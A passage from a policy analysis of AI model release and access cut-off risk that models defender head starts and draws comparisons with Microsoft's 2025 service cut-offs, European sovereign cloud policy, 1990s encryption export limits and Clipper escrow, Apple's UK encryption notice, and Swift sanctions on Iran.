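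Casual attackers change the result because they have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly 100% of it. If a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, and we ignore the fact that nobody can reverse the release, then release does more good than harm only if a unit in casual attackers' hands does less than about 0.11 units of harm. That is the difference between the 50% defenders gain and the 39% sophisticated attackers gain. The case for withholding a model therefore depends heavily on the harm amateurs would do with it, though public debate tends to focus on foreign states. Safeguards that experts can remove also have some value, because they may still stop people who don't know how to remove them.

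Commey assumed his rates rather than measuring them. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some settings, and the results depend strongly on the range of values he allows. He also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026 the most important substitute was another developer's open-weight release, which reached both groups on the same day. In that situation, withholding one American model delays everyone until the next Chinese release, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

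The model can help with that too. A period of early access for defenders works only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

with λ again the rate for sophisticated attackers. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so that μ is 4. A two-week head start like Z.ai's succeeds about 14% of the time, and a five-month one about 71%. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly the longer period before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues report that they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw is only the first step, though, and the head start protects only those systems whose owners install the fix before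 it ends.

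## Cloud services cut off by their providers

Governments and companies rented email, storage and computing power from a few American firms long before they rented AI models. Customers of these cloud services run the same risk of being cut off as users of a hosted model. In 2025, an international prosecutor, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli intelligence unit lost services from Microsoft. These cases show how customers react to a cut-off, both those who lose service and, in Europe, those who see it happen to others.

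### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and genocide. In February 2025, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from serving the person named. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and banks had frozen his accounts, according to PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025), an Associated Press report. Court staff told the agency that Microsoft had canceled his email address, forcing him to switch to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

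Microsoft disputes this. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, the company argues that the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. Microsoft has also said that it never stopped serving the court as a whole, and that it was in touch with the court from February until Khan's disconnection. In both accounts, Khan lost a Microsoft account because of the sanctions, but they differ over who took the last step. If Microsoft is right about the contacts, the court also had some warning.

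Microsoft says it then changed its policy, and when Washington sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, their email kept working. So a provider seems to have some choice in how it applies sanctions.

The court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025. The Stack describes openDesk as a bundle of at least nine open-source packages. The German state owns ZenDiS, the company that maintains it, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* puts the number of workstations involved at about 1,800. The license lets anyone keep and run the software, so the court could continue using its copy even if ZenDiS stopped supporting it,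 much as a company can with an open-weight model.

The court still needs other suppliers, and European ones can leave too. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). A Dutch firm may have American customers, banks or suppliers to lose.

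Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) reports that on October 9, 2026, the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court and set a six-month ultimatum. Accounts conflict on how this affected the court's computers. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish report, describes the sanctions as blocking Microsoft's services. But the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that the US Treasury had issued a license the same day allowing American firms to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. This finding is relayed in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, Russia's state news agency, which is unsympathetic to the court, though the story includes a comment from the State Department that such exemptions are common.

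Most likely, the sanctions forbid the services and the license, which has no fixed term, permits them. If so, the court can use American software only as long as the Treasury keeps the license in place, which is a strong argument for openDesk.

### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

European Union rules, like those of the United States, can cut off a Microsoft customer. On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian company 49.13% owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Employees lost their email and the company lost access to its data, although it had paid for its licenses in full. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that Nayara got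 no advance warning.

Nayara said Microsoft based the decision solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the European rules, and that neither American nor Indian law required it. Nayara sued for breach of contract in the Delhi High Court. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). The court then closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

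Microsoft said little in public about its reasons. In a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, it said it was committed to supporting its customers in India and worldwide and was in discussions with European authorities. No judge ruled on whether the sanctions required the suspension. But the sanctions were still in force when Microsoft restored the services, so either they had never required a complete halt or the company found a lawful way around one.

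In the meantime, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It was also suing to get Microsoft's services back, which was its first response even though it had as much reason as anyone to distrust the company. The outage lasted twelve days at most, and a backup arranged beforehand would have prevented much of the disruption.

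### The surveillance archive

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms forbid storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

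No government ordered the cut-off. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" but a company deciding what to sell and to whom. The unit had about six weeks' notice that a decision was coming, far more than Nayara got, and Microsoft went over the decision with the ministry. The cut-off covered only some storage and AI services, and Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products.

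Microsoft has never accepted the reporting in full. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By September it had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Its review relied on its own business records because it does not read customers' data. That promise is sensible for customers such as hospitals, but it meant Microsoft learned what the ministry was doing from the Guardian.

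Unit 8200 apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services (AWS). Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the account, which rests on unnamed sources.

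The court is leaving the big American providers for software it can keep, while Unit 8200, if the sources are right, moved from one big American provider to another, which could also cut it off. Their reasons for leaving probably explain the difference. The court has to worry about the US government, which Amazon must obey as much as Microsoft does. Unit 8200 had violated one company's terms of service, so it only needed a provider that enforced its terms differently or didn't yet know what the unit had done.

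This suggests that AI customers cut off for misuse will mostly look for a more lenient supplier, while those cut off for political reasons will look for a supplier in another jurisdiction or for their own copy of a model. Enforcement by a single company achieves little if its competitors will accept the customers it cuts off.

### Demand for European clouds

These customers were unusual, so a company that isn't under sanctions or involved in spying could reasonably conclude that its own risk of being cut off had barely changed. Many European customers are more pessimistic. In a 2026 survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 85% of respondents thought Germany too dependent on American cloud providers, according to OpenCloud's *Bitkom Cloud Report 2026*. In 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters analysis, the head of sovereignty at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's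 IT business, attributes the rising concern to the court's loss of Microsoft services and to limits on exports of AI models. The chief technology officer of IONOS, a German hosting company, says in the same article that the real value of a sovereign service is not having to worry that somebody will switch it off.

Two European providers report sharp rises in demand, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Nextcloud, which makes open-source office software, says demand is five times what it was at the start of President Trump's second term, and T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Both companies sell alternatives to American providers, and "demand" can include inquiries that don't lead to sales. Neither figure measures how many customers left an American provider.

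Signed contracts are better evidence. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts for sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years, to groups led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France. The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT the same month. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have put sovereignty requirements into recent tenders. It also lists ordinary outages among the reasons for concern, so the demand does not come only from fear of a deliberate cut-off.

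The sums are small, though. The Commission's contracts come to at most €30 million a year, while Europeans spent €61 billion on cloud services in 2024. Moving one percentage point of that market to European providers would take about twenty times the annual value of the contracts.

### The market share that hasn't moved

European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), the usual source for this figure. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European market. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

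A study for the European Parliament gives a slightly lower European share of 13%, according to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The lower figure may come from an older data series rather than a further fall. *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (Synergy Research Group, 2022) had already put the share at 13% in the second quarter of 2022, two points below the company's later figure for that year.

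The flat 15% and the 85% in Bitkom's survey may mean that Europeans object to American clouds but still renew their contracts, though the dates make this impossible to prove. Synergy published its figure on July 24, 2025, two months after the news about Khan's email and in the same week that Nayara was without its own email. A Commission draft from June 2026 repeats the series and describes the share as stagnant since 2022, so there is at least no sign of a rush to leave.

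Newer data cover the world as a whole but don't separate out Europe. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that cloud spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Google gained three points of share over the year while Amazon lost three. The German trade article *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that American suppliers rarely publish European results and that the AI boom, which is mostly happening in the United States, could hide a shift in Europe. A provider could lose many German ministries as customers without visibly affecting the fast-growing global total.

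Even if customers wanted to leave American cloud providers, their departure would take years to show. Le Monde Informatique attributes the American lead to the size of the providers' infrastructure, the range of their services and how deeply customers have built them into their own systems. A company that stores its data and runs a hundred programs in one cloud has to move all of them to leave. Replacing an AI model can be as simple as sending requests to a different address, though it is harder for a firm that has built products around one model. The cloud record therefore probably understates how quickly AI customers would leave if they became frightened.

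### What the American providers promised

Microsoft published its European commitments on April 30, 2025, between the sanctions on Khan and the news about the email account. It promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to make that promise binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend those operations.

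These promises would probably not have helped any of the customers who were cut off that year. Khan was one official of an international court, and the sanctions did not order Microsoft to suspend its European operations. Nayara is in India, and the rules that led to its cutoff came from Europe. Microsoft itself decided to cut off Unit 8200's services. The commitments address a larger fear, that the US government might one day force providers to cut off another country's entire government. That has never happened, but a government would pay a lot to protect itself against it.

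A promise to sue also doesn't keep the service running during the case, unless a court suspends the order first. The copy of the code in Switzerland offers more protection in principle, but no partner has yet had to try running Microsoft's cloud from it without Microsoft's engineers.

So providers have also set up clouds that others can run, or that can at least run separately from their other services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Amazon still owns it, but it has its own European companies and staff, and Amazon says it could keep operating if it were disconnected from the rest of the world. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, a joint venture with Google that runs Google's software. Microsoft has similar arrangements with Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, and Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary.

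The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. American sanctions and export controls can forbid the company to provide a service at all. An arrangement may protect customers against demands for their data but not against losing the service, or the reverse.

| Arrangement | If Washington demands data | If Washington orders the service to stop |
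|---|---|---|
| American provider's data center in Europe | The provider must generally hand over what it controls | The provider must stop, unless a court intervenes |
| Separate European cloud owned by an American company | The law may still reach the parent company | Local staff might keep it running, but nobody has tested this |
| European-controlled company running American software | Much harder to obtain | Service can continue, but updates may stop |
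| European provider running open-source software | Harder still | Service can continue unless the provider fears sanctions itself |

In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent, though this had not happened so far. Customers can limit the effect of a demand for their data by encrypting it and keeping the keys, since the provider can then hand over only unreadable text. Encryption does not prevent the provider from cutting off their service.

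A European company that runs American software is in much the same position as a firm with a downloaded AI model, in that it can keep what it has. But updates to cloud software include security fixes, and a service that has gone a year without them is a dangerous place to keep tax records. ProcoliX shows that the protection described in the last row is limited, because the court lost it as a supplier even though its ownership was European.

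Buyers seem willing to accept American software under European control. S3NS won a place in the Commission's €180 million program because it holds SecNumCloud certification, France's security standard for sensitive data. Some of the money Europe spends on independence from Google therefore goes to a company that depends on Google's software, which is reasonable as a hedge.

### The European sovereignty package

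On June 3, 2026, the European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package. It consists of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the package's figures of €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centers, and €100 billion for cloud and AI are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract, much of it from private investors.

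The cloud act would matter most to anyone worried about a cut-off, because it would bring sovereignty into the rules for public purchasing. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out its four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 requires infrastructure located in the EU.
- Level 2 requires the provider to demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
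- Level 3 adds tests of European ownership, control and staff.
- Level 4 requires transparency and control over the whole supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) overstates the case in arguing that the CLOUD Act prevents any American provider from legally meeting these standards. The claim may well be true of the upper levels, but an American company with a data center in Frankfurt should have no trouble meeting a requirement to put its infrastructure in Europe.

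Critics in Europe have the opposite complaint, that the act would leave most of the market as it is. Only especially sensitive data would need the top level, which excludes all non-European providers, and data of little sensitivity could stay at level 1. Großwald puts the most critical tier, including defense, at roughly 1%. Ströbele Romero also notes that the draft doesn't restrict who may build the new data centers it would speed up, and that the European Pirate Party, among others, expects this to entrench the large American companies. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, faults the text for never defining its central term.

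The small share is a fair objection if the aim is to build a European cloud industry, because defense ministries alone won't give suppliers enough customers. It is a weaker objection if the aim is to survive a cut-off. Losing its tax system or military communications would harm a state far more than losing a museum's ticketing software. A careful buyer would therefore reserve the strictest and most expensive standard for the services with the largest loss, L in the earlier formula. Much depends on whether officials classify their systems honestly, since every ministry will be tempted to call its data unimportant so it can keep the software it knows.

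The act is still a proposal. In early November 2026 the member states and the Parliament were working out their positions, and some members of the Parliament wanted public bodies to buy more from European clouds, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026). The Commission has also been using competition law. In June it decided that Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's cloud should face strict rules, as Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) reports. If those rules make it easier to move data between providers, they will reduce the damage from a cut-off even for customers who never leave.

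A European cloud also needs AI models to run on it. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe doesn't have to develop the most advanced AI itself to get the most value from it, and the Commission has shifted its emphasis to using AI in industry. A ministry could then meet the strictest standard for its servers and still have to choose between an American model that the US government can withdraw and a Chinese one that the ministry has downloaded.

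## Encryption export limits and key escrow in the 1990s

The cloud disputes are too recent to show whether worried customers eventually leave, but a dispute from the 1990s has a longer record. The United States government feared that the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, would stop intelligence agencies and police from reading what they intercepted. It therefore let companies sell only weak encryption to most foreign customers. It also promoted Clipper, a chip that encrypted phone calls strongly but gave the authorities a way to recover the key. Critics predicted that customers would turn to products from countries without such rules.

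### The 40-bit limit

American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department license to export it. Officials decided case by case and did not have to explain a refusal. From 1992, companies could more easily export mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by an expert committee of the National Research Council. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger products.

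An encryption key is a number, so an attacker can find it by trying every possibility. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at MIT also took eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that could have tried every key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys, and the same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. The committee found no technical basis for the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

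The export limit also weakened encryption in the United States, where no law restricted it. Companies didn't want to market and support two versions of a product, so many sold everyone the exportable one. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser. The one sold in American shops had keys of up to 128 bits, but the free download had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get.

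### How key escrow worked

The White House announced Clipper on April 16, 1993, and the government adopted it as a voluntary federal standard ten months later, according to ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals. Under key escrow, somebody other than the user keeps a copy of a key for use in defined circumstances. Clipper did this in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own secret key. Two federal agencies each kept half of that key.
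2. When two people began a secure call, their devices agreed on a session key, a new key for that call only, and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip encrypted the session key with its own secret key, added its serial number, and encrypted this package with another key that all Clipper chips shared. It sent the package at the start of the call.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call, opened the package with the shared key and read the serial number.
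5. They took the number to the two agencies, combined the halves of the chip's secret key, and used it to recover the session key and then the conversation.

NIST, the government's standards institute, called the package the Law Enforcement Access Field. The government classified both the cipher and the method of making the package, so outside experts could not check the design.

The scheme worked only if callers sent a genuine package. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could send a false one that the receiving chip would accept. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would not help an outsider break into a call, but it would let two people use the government's strong cipher for a conversation that the police could not unscramble. NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic objective, and that no other technology gave users strong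 security while preserving lawful wiretaps.

Criminals didn't need Blaze's trick, because Clipper was voluntary and they could use other encryption instead. Only a ban on other encryption could have removed that option, and the National Research Council's committee advised against one. It noted that people could encrypt their data with another program before it reached an escrowed device.

AT&T was the only company to build a commercial product around the Clipper chip, as Blaze recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photo caption on Flickr. The product was a box that sat between a telephone and its handset. A government memo published by the privacy group EPIC (1993) proposed buying 9,000 of them for about $9 million, preferably with money from the Justice Department's fund of seized assets. The FBI did buy 9,000, but the program otherwise failed, according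 to a description of *Privacy on the Line*, a book on the politics of wiretapping, on the book site Skoob. According to the same description, the public had sent in 300 letters against the standard and two in favor.

The Clipper chip's main known customer was the government that had promoted it. Clipper can't have driven many users to foreign products, since so few people used it. Most callers had no encryption before Clipper and continued without it, so their calls remained as easy to tap as before.

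### Counting foreign products

The export limits are a better test of displacement because they affected software that people already bought. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. It considered the foreign products about as good as the American ones, but it had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of all those it found. When the committee read some of the foreign brochures, it found basic mistakes. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by its maker. The committee had no reason to think American security products were better on average. Still, a buyer who switched to a foreign product for its longer keys could easily have ended up with poor protection.

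*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) listed 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. It reported that development was spreading to more countries, with especially fast growth in products that protect communications, such as secure email.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise seventeen years later and found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. The foreign products included 104 for messaging and 68 for email. In a blog post, *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, Schneier (2016) counted at least 587 companies and other suppliers, about two thirds of them foreign. He warned that the database was incomplete and contained errors, and asked readers for corrections.

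The 1999 survey counted 805 products but left out American ones, so the comparable figure for 2016 is 546. The drop doesn't prove that the foreign industry shrank, because the count depends on how hard the compilers look. Very few products appear in both surveys, which is a more reliable finding. Encryption products came and went quickly, and new suppliers kept replacing old ones without much difficulty.

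According to Schneier and colleagues, the 1999 survey showed that the export limits had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world and had put American companies at a disadvantage. The first claim is too strong, since nobody knows how many products there would have been without the limits. But the survey does show that a determined foreign buyer had plenty of choice.

### Whether customers bought them

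Few foreign customers had switched by 1996. The committee found that they kept buying American software, despite knowing its encryption was weak, because they preferred the package as a whole. A government study published that January found no foreign manufacturer that made general-purpose software with encryption. Foreign companies made specialized security programs, which were less convenient than encryption built into a word processor or an email system. Companies bought Lotus Notes, for example, mainly so that their staff could work together, though they also needed its encryption. In the earlier formula, weak encryption only slightly reduced V, the value of the American product.

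Customers who cared most about security were the most likely to leave. A software trade association told the committee that one American company had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES-based encryption to a foreign firm. Another company estimated that its European division had lost half its business with banks, defense companies, telecom firms and government agencies. After the State Department delayed an export to an American bank's branch in China because of the country's human rights record, a Swiss firm won the contract.

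These examples came from an industry that wanted the limits lifted. Intelligence officials thought the claimed losses were considerably overstated. The committee could not determine the true losses, because customers rarely tell losing bidders why they lost. Some foreign customers never approached American suppliers, knowing how long a license would take. In one survey, known losses in 1993 totaled $160 million, less than 0.1 percent of an information technology market worth about $193 billion. Estimates of the market that the limits might affect ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions.

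Neither later survey counted sales, so they can't show whether more customers switched after 1996. The committee had warned that foreign competitors could emerge if the limits stayed too strict, but the government relaxed them before that prediction was fully tested.

### What delay was worth

Officials defended the limits as a way to gain time. Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose access to more and more communications in the long run. Much intercepted traffic was still unencrypted, and delaying the spread of encryption kept it readable for longer.

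The committee agreed that the limits had slowed the spread of encryption, but it was unsure by how much. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could buy it, so indifference probably caused some of the delay. Major powers had their own strong ciphers, which American export rules couldn't restrict. The delay therefore mainly kept the communications of smaller governments and private organizations readable to American intelligence. The amount of useful intelligence this produced remained secret, so outsiders could not easily weigh it against the lost sales.

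Two cases made the policy look absurd. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and somebody else posted it on the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations, then closed the case without charges in January 1996. In the other case, the State Department allowed the export of a book by Schneier that contained printed encryption code but blocked the export of a disk with the same code. Critics pointed out that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

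The committee found some logic in both decisions. A couple of copies of PGP abroad would not matter to an intelligence agency, but 20 million might. Typing in code from a book takes effort and introduces mistakes. Officials didn't need any one barrier to stop everyone, as long as the barriers together deterred most people.

If customers had moved to foreign suppliers, the government would also have lost information, because American companies had to explain how their products worked when they applied for export licenses and foreign companies did not. The committee therefore recommended relaxing the limits without abolishing them. It wanted to let companies export 56-bit DES freely, because it expected many foreign customers to accept that rather than buy something stronger from a foreign supplier. The remaining limits would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. In effect, the committee advised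 the government to accept less access to each user to keep more users on American products.

### Relaxation from 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* says companies could then export software with 56-bit keys if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery. Key recovery was a broader version of escrow, in which the spare key might stay with a customer's own network administrator. Customers had not wanted escrow for its own sake, so the government used export permission to reward companies that built it.

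The committee had thought that DES, the 56-bit standard, would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department published rules that simplified exports of strong encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and the power to examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Lost sales were only one of the pressures for change. In 1996 a federal judge had ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the rules. We can't tell from this history how much the fear of displacement alone influenced the government.

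Weak encryption outlasted the policy because many websites and browsers kept the code for export-grade keys so that they could still connect to older software. In 2015 security researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a user and a website force the connection down to 512-bit keys. These keys are used to set up a secure connection and are a different kind from the 40-bit ones, and 512 bits was the most the old export rules had allowed for them. By then, breaking one of the keys in the FREAK attack took hours and about $100 of rented computing. The victims could be Americans, whom the limits were never meant to affect. A remote shutdown control built into AI chips could cause a similar problem, since it would stay in the hardware after the policy changed and attackers might learn to use it.

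### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Britain has revived the argument over access to keys. Apple normally holds the keys to the backups and photos that customers store in iCloud, so it can give investigators readable data. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of this data on the customer's devices, where Apple can't access them.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to this protected data. According to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*, the order reportedly also covered users outside the United Kingdom. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month. American officials objected, and President Trump compared the demand to something one might hear about in China. Britain reportedly replaced the order with one believed to apply only to the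 United Kingdom. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, Apple's first legal challenge ended in October 2025, but the company said it still could not offer the feature in Britain.

On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a "technical capability notice". Ministers had refused for almost two years to say whether one existed. But the tribunal inferred that they had authorized briefings to newspapers about it, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful. That question should come up at a hearing in the first half of 2027, which will combine Apple's challenge with one from Privacy International and other campaigners. As of November 21, new users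 in Britain could not turn the feature on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

The government says Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said they expected the details of any scheme for government access to become public but did not think criminals would simply switch services as a result.

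In 2016, when American politicians were considering similar demands, Schneier had predicted a stronger reaction. He told The Daily Dot that if the law put backdoors in American products, suppliers in Finland would make a selling point of it. His survey had found that foreign companies rarely mentioned possible American backdoors in their marketing.

Nobody has published figures showing which prediction fits Britain. GCHQ's is probably more likely to hold, at least for ordinary users, because a British customer who does nothing stays with iCloud, where Apple holds the keys. Leaving means finding another service and moving years of photos to it. People with something to hide have more reason to make the effort and, judging by Schneier's list, would have plenty of services to choose from.

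### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Encryption was easy to replace because the mathematics was public and a single programmer could write a useful product, as Zimmermann did with PGP. The committee expected foreign competitors to appear more easily in software than in industries such as aircraft because software took less capital. Encryption had hundreds of suppliers, but training a frontier AI model costs far too much for that many to offer their own. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copying the model is much like copying PGP. Foreign buyers of AI therefore depend on a few companies to keep releasing models.

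The export limits also imposed a known defect, so a German bank buying a 40-bit product could decide whether it was good enough. A company using a hosted AI model gets the full product but has to guess whether somebody will cut off access. That uncertainty could worry some customers more than a known weakness would, while others would ignore it until something happened.

Key escrow gave the government the power to read conversations, but not to stop them. A customer who fears being cut off from an AI model can keep a second one ready, and will know at once when the cut-off comes. The target of a wiretap may never learn of it, and a spare phone can't protect a secret already sent over the first one. People who objected to escrow therefore had to avoid Clipper completely, while people who fear a shutdown can often keep using the model and have a backup. A shutdown option would probably drive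 away fewer users than the public rejection of Clipper suggests.

The operator of a hosted AI model can usually read what users send as well as cut off their access. A law firm worried about its clients' secrets may therefore move to a downloaded model even if the operator promises never to cut off the firm's access.

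## Financial sanctions and the payment systems built to avoid them

A company that disliked American encryption could switch to a foreign product on its own, but a bank can pay other banks only through a system they share. The United States and its allies have used this dependence to cut off banks in Iran and Russia. Both countries looked for substitutes, as did some governments whose banks had not been cut off.

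### How exclusion from Swift works

Swift carries the messages banks send each other about payments, but it doesn't move the money. Suppose a Brazilian company owes dollars to a Polish supplier. The company's bank sends a Swift message to the correspondent bank that holds its dollar account, usually in the United States. The correspondent takes the money from that account and passes it on towards the supplier's bank. Swift says its network connects more than 11,000 banks, other financial institutions and companies in over 200 countries and territories.

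A bank that loses access to Swift can still send instructions by email or telephone. Other banks then have to check by hand that each instruction is genuine, and few will do this for a customer under sanctions. Exclusion from Swift doesn't freeze the bank's money. The United States can also block a bank's dollar payments without involving Swift, by forbidding American correspondent banks to serve it. A bank trying to escape American sanctions therefore needs a replacement for the dollar as well as for Swift.

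Swift is a Belgium-based cooperative of member institutions. It follows EU sanctions law and maintains that only governments can decide whom to exclude.

### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In March 2012 the EU barred Swift from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, as part of the pressure over Iran's nuclear program. Swift disconnected them, then reconnected many of them in January 2016 after the EU removed them from the list. In a memo favoring a second cut-off, FDD (2018) called the first one crippling. But Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from losing Swift.

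On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran. The US Treasury warned that it would impose sanctions on messaging services such as Swift unless they disconnected Iran's central bank and other listed banks by November 4, FDD reports. The EU still supported the agreement and had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions. Swift suspended certain Iranian banks that November anyway. It called the step "regrettable" and said it was meant to protect the stability of the financial system, but did not mention the American threat.

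Iranian banks had depended on a European company under European law, and American pressure still affected them. A company that replaces an American AI model with one hosted in a third country could be exposed to the same pressure if the new supplier needs American customers, chips or banks.

In 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX to keep some trade with Iran going. This clearing house would match what European importers owed Iran against what Iran owed European exporters, so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Despite the three governments' backing, European companies with business in America had little reason to risk using it.

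### Russia in 2014 and 2022

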